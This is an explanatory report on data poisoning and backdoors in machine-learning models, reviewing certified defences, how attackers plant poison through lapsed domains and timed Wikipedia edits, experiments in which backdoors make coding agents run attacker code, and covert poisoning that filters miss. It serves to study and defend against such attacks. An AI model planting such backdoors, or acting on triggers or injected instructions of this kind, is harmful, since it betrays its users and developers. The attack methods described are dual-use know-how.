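# Provable safeguards against data poisoning and adversarial manipulation of AI

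## What counts as a provable safeguard

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or changes some of the examples a machine-learning system learns from. A developer who does not notice then trains a model that behaves partly as the attacker wants. Filters and detectors stop many such attacks, but a provable safeguard comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can succeed, even one that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have such proofs for some models and some attackers, and how much protection a proof gives depends heavily on its exact wording.

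### Training, and when attacks happen

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers little by little until the outputs fit a collection of examples. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate". Large language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of material, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers make the model usable by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of output that people prefer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes pretraining text as plentiful but low in quality, and post-training data as scarce but good.

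Data poisoning happens during training, and its aim may be to make the whole model worse or to make it get a few chosen inputs wrong. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In the first published backdoor attack, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. Early triggers for text were odd strings such as "cf", according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*; later ones can be a style of sentence. Attackers measure their results by the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the intended behaviour occurs. They also want the model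 to perform normally on all other inputs, to avoid suspicion.

The vocabulary is loose, as Fendley and colleagues complain. Some researchers use "poisoning" for any tampering with training, including model poisoning, where the attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model. In data poisoning proper, the attacker supplies examples and the developer does the training.

Other attacks target the model after training. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make the model get it wrong. Stickers on a road sign, for example, have fooled an image classifier. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a language model that reads the text follows them, for instance by forwarding a user's messages to a stranger. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Backdoor attacks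 involve both stages, because the attacker must first poison the training data and later present the trigger to the trained model.

### Threat models, budgets and certificates

Nobody can prove that a system is safe against everything, so every proof starts from a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) distinguishes defences by their threat models. One model might let the attacker change labels but not texts. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the attacker can add examples but not change existing ones, because adding data may require only a user account, while editing stored data requires breaking into the system. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) separates bounded attacks from unbounded ones,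 in which the attacker can insert any data.

Proofs tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model's design, the dataset, the training settings and the order in which the examples arrive. Security engineers have long regarded reliance on secrecy as bad practice, and a guarantee that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same powers.

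The poisoning budget is the largest number or share of training examples that the attacker is assumed to control. The two ways of stating it come apart as datasets grow: 0.05% is five emails in a set of 10,000, and half a million documents in a set of a billion. For language models the count may be the more telling figure, going by measured attacks such as those in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Even counts need care. Ghitu and Wicker write the budget as

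|D △ D̃| ≤ r

where D is the original dataset, D̃ is the poisoned one, and the triangle stands for the symmetric difference, meaning all the examples that appear in one set and not in the other. Adding an email costs the attacker one unit. Replacing an email costs two, since one example disappears and another arrives.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the stated threat model can change a given output, or push the model's error above a stated level. Suppose a spam filter trained on 10,000 emails marks a new message as spam. A certificate for that verdict might guarantee that the filter would still mark the message as spam if an attacker replaced any 5 of the training emails with anything and the filter were retrained from scratch. There are about 8 × 10^17 ways to choose the five emails, and many possible replacements for each, so testing every attack is impossible and the guarantee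 has to be proved mathematically.

A certificate's certified radius is the largest attack size it covers, here five replacements (or ten units, in Ghitu and Wicker's way of counting). For adversarial examples, the radius is a distance between inputs instead of a number of training examples. The radius is usually a lower bound on what the model can withstand, so flipping the verdict might take six replacements or sixty. Many methods rely on approximations that make the proof easier but the radius smaller, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) classes their results as incomplete for that reason. Such a method can fail to certify an output even when no successful attack exists. Some certificates are also probabilistic, meaning the guarantee itself has a small chance of being wrong.

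### How to read a certificate

A certificate holds only within its threat model. The spam filter's guarantee does not apply to an attacker who controls six training emails, an employee who tampers with the training code, or a spammer who ignores the training data and rewords the message until it gets through. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) compared sixteen methods, including its own, and only four covered backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the input at the time of use. A certificate for one email does not cover the same email with a trigger added, because that is a different input.

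Assumptions about the defender and the data matter just as much. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that, for two simple image-sorting tasks, error would stay at or below 4% even if the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. That result assumed the defender knew the true average of each class and could discard points far from it. When the defender had to estimate those averages from the poisoned data, as any real defender would, the same amount of poison raised the error on one of the tasks by 37%. Hammoudeh notes that a guarantee that assumes the data follow a particular statistical pattern no longer applies if they don't.

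Most certificates for single outputs prove that the output is unchanged, not that it is correct. Ghitu and Wicker define their radius by comparing what a model generates after training on poisoned data with what it would have generated after training on the original data. This definition does not depend on the right answer, so a filter that wrongly lets a scam through can have a valid certificate for that mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and that are also certified at a given attack size. Suppose the filter judges 950 of 1,000 test emails correctly, and 700 of those verdicts have certificates for five replacements. Its certified accuracy at that size is 70%. The other 250 correct verdicts may be safe too, but nobody has proved it.

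Some methods work even if the training data was already poisoned when the certificate was computed, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If an attacker has replaced at most five of the filter's 10,000 emails, then the clean dataset, which the developer never saw, is within five replacements of the one used. A verdict certified for five replacements is therefore the verdict the clean data would have produced. The developer does not need to know which emails are bad, or whether any are. But the budget must be at least as large as the number of emails the attacker replaced. If the attacker planted 500, the verdict may already be the one the attacker wanted, and a certificate for five replacements would show only that replacing any five emails would not change it.

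Finally, a certificate may cover one input rather than the whole model. Gosch and colleagues define robustness certificates this way, as guarantees about the prediction for a given test point. Each new email needs its own calculation, which may give a radius of forty or of zero. Certifying a thousand test emails gives a fair idea of how often the filter is protected, but it doesn't prove anything about other emails.

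Steinhardt and colleagues instead bounded the error of the model as a whole, though only approximately and for small classifiers. Such a bound covers unseen inputs, but the attacker can still choose which inputs the model gets wrong. A 4% error rate is tolerable if the mistakes are scattered at random, but less so if they include every message from one fraudster. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, so it can do damage while barely raising the average error.

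### Why researchers wanted proofs

Most defences are empirical rather than certified. They have stopped the attacks tried against them, but there is no proof that they will stop others. They can work well, and Hammoudeh recommends using empirical and certified defences together. However, an attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it, and the range of possible attacks is close to limitless, so a good record against known attacks cannot rule out failure against a new one.

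Researchers have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial examples. NIST describes how one pair of researchers got past ten detection methods, and how another team later defeated thirteen published defences by tailoring an attack to each. Hammoudeh cites the brittleness of these defences as a main reason certified ones emerged.

A common defence against poisoning is data sanitisation, in which the developer removes training examples that look anomalous and trains on the rest. It relies on the plausible assumption that harmful poison should look different from ordinary data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The filters caught all the attacks they tried first, which came from the existing literature. A developer who stopped testing there would have wrongly concluded that the filters were secure.

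They then designed new attacks to evade the filters, coordinating the poisoned examples so that each could look normal. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised a classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron email collection, a standard spam-detection dataset, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label as favourable or unfavourable. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the training procedure, the clean data and the test set. The models were also simple linear classifiers, so the results are little guide to how a present-day language model would fare. But testing filters only against attackers who have not taken them into account, as the original tests did, would be a problem for those models too.

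NIST compares machine learning with modern cryptography, which often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no equivalent proofs, and developers adopt protections because they appear to work. For poisoning in particular, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) says that best practice gives no guarantee, even with the latest defences.

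### The question

Koh and colleagues were concerned with datasets too large for people to inspect by hand, which is the normal situation in pretraining on the open web. This scale rules out some assumptions that are reasonable for smaller datasets. Gosch and colleagues, for example, assume that part of the data is known to be uncorrupted, which is much harder to justify for billions of unchecked web pages than for a small dataset with a careful owner.

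Suppose a developer trains a model on data that nobody has read, and an attacker wrote some unknown part of it. Is there a proof that an attacker with a realistic budget cannot change what the model does, even if nobody has vouched for the data? Any answer has to specify the attacker, the budget, the outputs the proof covers, and the size of model for which someone has carried it out. As of March 2025, NIST still listed the use of certified defences on very large models as an unsolved challenge.

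## How poisoned text reaches training data and how little of it is needed

A proof that a model withstands five poisoned examples is of little use if an attacker can easily plant five thousand. To choose a realistic poisoning budget, a developer needs to know how much material an outsider can get into a training set and how much is enough to change the model. Researchers have estimated both, but only for particular datasets and for models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

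### Ways in

The best-known estimate of what an outsider can reach comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. They studied how people assembled and shared large datasets at the time, and found that they could have poisoned ten popular ones. One was LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Its makers published a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer who wanted the dataset downloaded the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses belonged to domains whose owners had let the registration lapse. Anyone could buy such a domain and put different pictures there, and later downloads of the dataset would include them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. (Publishing a digital fingerprint of each original file lets developers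 spot the swap, at least for files that should never change.)

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack through Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopaedia, not on the live pages. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will copy a page can edit it just beforehand, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The researchers estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) could be altered this way. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, calculated that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset typical of those used for pretraining. These figures are upper limits based only on timing. To reach them, an attacker would have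 to edit a huge number of pages in short windows without having the accounts blocked.

Carlini and colleagues notified the datasets' maintainers and suggested fixes, so the weaknesses they described in 2023 may have been fixed. But pretraining still draws on the open web, where anyone can publish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which planted content entered realistic web-crawl pipelines. Still, an attacker who publishes a page can't be sure that a developer will collect it and keep it. The AI company Anthropic considers this the attacker's main constraint, more than the number of examples an attack needs.

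Post-training data is usually smaller and better guarded, but some of it comes from outside the company. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy it from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. Developers also reuse other people's datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. A poisoned checkpoint is a case of model poisoning, and a certificate based on the number of bad training examples gives no protection against it. If a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model with a certified method, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning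 data.

Prompt injection can also poison the data used to train agents. Developers often train new agents on recordings of existing agents working on live websites. If one of those websites contains an injection and the existing agent obeys it, the recording of its misbehaviour can become a training example without the attacker needing access to the dataset.

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text. Both aim to make models worse, not to plant backdoors. They still matter for the choice of poisoning budget, because a campaign with many willing website owners could place more text,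 across more domains, than a single attacker.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned text an attack needs as a share of the training set. This made large models seem hard to attack, because developers train them on more text. But larger models also learn more from each example, and it was unclear which effect would be larger.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in October 2025 with the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning yet. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned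 documents at random positions in the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with only 100 the attack failed at every size.

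The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. They made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor still worked in the largest models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller than in the smallest.

The results for different model sizes were similar but not identical. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model given 250 poisoned documents broke down later than the others, and its perplexity rose only about half as much. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed about 150 to 250. With 500 documents, the curves for all sizes largely overlapped.

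Gibberish suits this experiment because the researchers could measure it in a pretrained model without any post-training. Making a model produce gibberish is a fairly mild attack, though someone could use it to make models fail when they read a particular website. Souly and colleagues therefore also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, instead of starting from scratch. The added training data contained between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, regardless of their share of the data.

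The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch. A model's parameters change after each batch, and the researchers suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate updates, but they did not establish this. An outsider whose documents are scattered through a web-scale dataset would rarely have so many in one batch.

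When training continued on clean text, the German backdoor's attack success rate fell slowly from near 100% over at least 1,700 further steps. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such cases and declined to draw a general rule from them. These runs give no basis for calculating how much clean data would be enough to remove a backdoor.

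The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and of GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for the latter. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, which is closer to what a real attacker might want. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

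### A backdoor that survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the post-training that every commercial model goes through, and they called earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026, using a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the main experiments, 0.1% of that text was poison and all the post-training data was clean.

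Post-training turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. Its three stages were fine-tuning on good answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. If the backdoor worked, the trigger would make the agent write a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chose.

The attacker in this threat model can only add text to the pretraining data and does not know the model's design, its post-training or how the developer will deploy it. Certificates usually assume a much stronger, fully informed attacker.

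Hu and colleagues gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let it attempt each request 32 times. Their main attack success rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 32 attempts contained the malicious command. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger many times while the attacker needs to succeed only once. The success rate per attempt is much lower, and it better reflects the risk to a user who makes a single request.

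| Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 attempts | Lowest and highest of three training runs | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The training runs varied widely, especially at the two smaller sizes. If every attempt by the 1.7-billion-parameter agents had had the same 10.9% chance of success, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 97% of requests. The measured figure was 51.9%, so some requests and runs were much more vulnerable than others.

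These results are for a trigger made of ordinary text that a victim's own request might contain. Hu and colleagues also tested a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Its success rates were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, again rising with model size. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more. All these figures come from the more effective of two styles, and with the other style the ordinary trigger worked on only 3.2% of requests at the largest model size. A low success rate in an experiment may therefore only mean that the researchers used weak poison.

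Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. Straight after pretraining, the largest models wrote the command in response to 30.2% of requests on average, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85%. The average was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and barely changed in the later stages. Hu and colleagues suggest that the early figures were low because the models had not yet learned the conversational format in which they would receive requests. If so, the clean fine-tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching the models to act as agents.

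Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned one, and produced exactly the expected command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. Without the trigger, they wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, while models trained without poison never wrote it.

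The main result required poisoning 0.1% of the training data. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million of these short documents. That share is below the 0.27% ceiling for timed Wikipedia edits, but the document count is far above the few hundred that were enough to produce gibberish.

### Comparing the two results

Some of the results Hu and colleagues got with smaller amounts appear to contradict the earlier study. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the finished agents never wrote the malicious command. But these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for those of Souly and colleagues. The 250 documents therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, around an eighth of the amount that produced gibberish in the earlier study.

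A fairer comparison is the lowest poisoning rate in their main series, 0.0005%. This came to 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments. They tested it in one 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare trigger. With the trigger, the finished agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 14 of 1,000 requests (1.4%), and in 0.07% of all attempts. It never wrote the command on the same requests without the trigger.

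Roughly the same amount of text reliably planted a harmless backdoor in a pretrained model and planted a harmful one that rarely worked in a finished agent. The result for the agent comes from one training run, and a similar run with twenty times as many documents had a lower rate, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. Even at such a low rate, an agent that handles millions of requests could do real damage. One person could publish a few hundred thousand tokens, so a developer has good reason to want protection against at least that much.

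The required number of poisoned documents stayed nearly constant while the clean data grew more than twentyfold. This is good evidence for that range, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents, or half a million tokens, will compromise any model. The largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly forty times larger, and 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000004% of it, so any claim that the required number stays constant at that scale is a guess.

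The main experiments of Hu and colleagues cannot settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters, because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. They do show that larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. In some additional runs, the researchers matched the amount of text to the model's size. With the rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These rates are neither constant nor steadily rising, and with one run at each size it is hard to conclude anything from them.

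Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Anthropic is more cautious about the earlier results, saying it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. This caution seems better founded, since a trend across three sizes, the largest about seven times the smallest, is weak evidence of how models hundreds of times larger will behave. Commercial training also differs because many developers now add an intermediate stage that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on backdoors is unknown. Both studies placed the poison directly in the training set, so neither measured how much of it a developer's filters would have removed.

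These results don't show that smaller amounts of poison are safe. A better-designed attack might succeed with fewer than 100 documents, just as one style of document far outperformed the other in the agent experiments. A certificate would need a certified radius of at least 250 documents to cover even the gibberish attack.

Most of the learning theory on corrupted data expresses how much an attacker can corrupt as a share of the training data. Even a count of documents can mislead, because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. A certificate for 250 documents therefore means little unless it also limits their length or counts the pieces into which the developer cuts them for training.

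## Why web-scale training data cannot be audited in full

The simplest defence against poisoned documents would be to find and delete them. A careful person could do this for a few thousand emails, but a large language model's training data contains too much text for any group of people to read. Software that can search all of it must be told what to search for.

### Reading, sampling and filtering

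The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the full training data of its OLMo 2 models, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Some commercial training sets are several times larger. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the model must have processed a little over 15 trillion tokens.

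A token is about three-quarters of an English word. One person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 86,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. A team of 86,000 people, each reading 40 hours a week, would need a little over four years.

Auditors of company accounts face a milder version of this problem and deal with it by checking a random sample. Sampling works well when errors are common, but poison can be very rare. Suppose a dataset has 10 billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. The chance that a random sample contains at least one of them is approximately

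1 − (1 − n/N)^k

where n is the size of the sample, N is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned documents. For a sample of one million, this comes to about 2.5%. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 119 million documents. At 1,500 tokens each, one person would need roughly a thousand years to read them. The sample would contain about three poisoned documents on average, and the reader would still have to recognise them.

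Software can scan every document, so developers use automated filters. At this scale, even an accurate filter produces a huge number of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag 100 million of them. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned documents, only one flagged document in 400,000 will be poisoned, and no team could check them all.

The developer could still delete everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of the data may hardly matter, since developers already discard much of what they collect from the web. False alarms make it hard to investigate an attack, but they don't make filtering pointless. Missed poison is a bigger problem. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would have stopped it. But an attacker can publish more documents to make up for those removed,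 and nobody can measure how often a filter misses an unknown kind of poison.

### What audits of real datasets found

Several research groups have used software to examine web-scale datasets, including an early study of C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a filtered collection of English web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) counted which websites C4's text came from and searched it for questions from standard AI tests. They found more text than expected from patents and US military websites, along with machine-translated passages and some of the test questions. They also found that filtering with a list of banned words had disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. An audit like this can describe a dataset's sources and some of its faults, but it cannot show whether someone planted a particular page, because a planted page can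 come from an ordinary website and contain no banned words.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023) presents general tools for the same purpose, which can count features across a very large collection and search it for chosen text. The study found that about half the documents in two widely used datasets were duplicates. A malicious page posted 250 times would hardly stand out in such a collection, although removing duplicates would reduce the attack to a single copy. A developer who has heard that a certain phrase is a trigger can use such tools to find every document that contains it, but a developer who doesn't know the phrase can't search for it.

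Investigators can find some harmful images in a web-scale dataset when they know what to look for, as a search of LAION-5B showed. Like the smaller LAION-400M, LAION-5B is a list of links to captioned images. It has more than five billion of them, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included images of child sexual abuse. The investigators used hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, to recognise images that the authorities already knew about. They found more than 1,000 after checking only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), so the full number was probably higher.

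The organisation LAION took its LAION-5B dataset offline and later released a cleaned version, as 404 Media reported. By then developers had copied the original and trained models on it. Stanford's investigators urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete that set or have it cleaned, according to Fortune (2023).

These were unusually good conditions for an audit, because the law defines the forbidden material and organisations maintain lists of known examples. Even so, the images had stayed in a widely used public dataset. Newly created poison files appear on no list, so matching hashes cannot find them.

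A newer approach starts from a model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues built for the OLMo models, finds training documents that contain strings of words from that answer. The developers first sort every position in the dataset by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The software can then look up a phrase without scanning all 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

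This could help after an attack. If an agent wrote a malicious command, a developer could search for that exact command and might find the documents the agent learned it from. The tool would be little help with the gibberish backdoor, because the model produces new nonsense that matches no document. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. Other methods try to estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but they need too much computation for datasets of this size. All these tools need access to the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret.

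### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Koh and colleagues got poisoned data past filters by making it look normal, though they showed this only against simple classifiers. Recent work on language models suggests that poisoned data can be too subtle to detect, even for someone who knows how the attack works.

This work builds on a finding called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. Researchers instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes began to praise cats too. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed of limited use to an attacker.

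Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a way around that limit. They used Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset with 52,000 everyday requests, and had a "teacher" model write a short answer to each. They gave the teacher hidden instructions to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 keyword patterns for the target, such as "British" or "sterling". They also deleted answers in which another language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining examples looked like material for teaching a model to be brief. One pairs a request to explain what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

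The researchers fine-tuned four "student" models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They asked each student 50 versions of the request "Name your favourite ...". Students trained on clean short answers almost never named the target, but most of those trained on the poisoned answers named it often, even when teacher and student came from different companies. Three further models picked up the preferences unevenly. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters named Reagan 74% of the time, while Gemma 4 with 12 billion did so only 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception as a teacher, because it failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset.

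Draganov and colleagues count eleven defences that they applied to the data before training. One was a baseline that removed a random tenth of the examples, so the attack faced ten actual defences. The table gives results for the baseline and five of the others, averaged over the four targets and the two GPT-4.1 models. Gemma 3 was the teacher in every case.

| Defence applied before training | Answers naming the target |
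|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% (baseline) | 58% |
| Remove examples with unusual words, judged against ordinary data | 59% |
| Remove examples with unusual words, judged against a clean version of the same dataset | 60% |
| Language-model judge that does not know about the attack | 57% |
| Language-model judge that knows the target and the method | 51% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 36% |

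None of the four filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples for any target, similar to the share they flagged in clean data. The tools did work on other attacks. The simpler versions of both kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that used the odd string "BadMagick" as a trigger, and a judge with full information removed every example of two other covert attacks while keeping all the clean examples.

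Paraphrasing cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, although the researchers described the reductions as marginal. But the same model's mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A developer who didn't know the target could not tell whether to expect a fall or a rise.

The other five defences did no better overall. Four converted each example into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for outliers. The fifth was a classifier that the researchers trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It reduced mentions of Stalin to zero, but the rates for the other three targets stayed between 34% and 56%.

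Nobody knows exactly how the preference gets through. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models learn common associations between small habits of wording and particular subjects. That would explain why the effect transfers between model families and survives paraphrasing, but they have not identified the habits involved.

Phantom Transfer has limits that matter for the open web. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Using 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. An outsider who controls a tiny fraction of a web crawl therefore has little reason to expect Phantom Transfer to work. All the experiments involved fine-tuning, and the attack changed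 stated preferences, which is much less dangerous than running an attacker's code. The researchers also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

The more plausible attacker is a supplier who sells or gives away a complete fine-tuning dataset. The supplier controls all of the data, and a developer might judge it harmless after reading samples and running filters. In that situation, these results are a serious warning about filters, though they are experimental and do not prove that no filter could work.

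Draganov and colleagues also tried to detect the attack after training. Direct questioning worked on the ordinary version of the attack, where a language model judging the answers flagged the pro-Reagan model in 100% of its evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interrogates another, barely distinguished the two models. A third method, which starts the model's reply with words such as "My loyalty is to" and lets it continue, gave mixed results.

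The researchers then made a backdoored version by poisoning half of the training examples, so that a mention of Reagan made the model more likely to favour Catholicism. Questioning and prepared openings worked much less well on this version, probably because an auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it. Developers can also scan a trained model for triggers directly, but that method has its own problems.

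### Fingerprints and signatures

Cryptography can prove some things about training data that reading it cannot. The most basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Published hashes would let users detect pictures swapped in after someone bought a lapsed domain, but not a malicious Wikipedia edit made just before the snapshot, because the publisher would compute the hash from the poisoned version.

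A developer can also use hashes to commit to an entire dataset without revealing any of it. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeats this until only one hash is left, and publishes that hash. The structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer can later prove that a given document was included by supplying the document and one hash from each level of the tree, or about 34 hashes for a dataset of 10 billion documents.

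A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular secret key approved a file, and that the file has not changed since. A chain of signatures can record who wrote a document, who collected it and who filtered it, which makes it harder to slip in text under someone else's name. But attackers can sign their own web pages too, and a valid signature on a poisoned page shows only who published it.

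### Proofs of training

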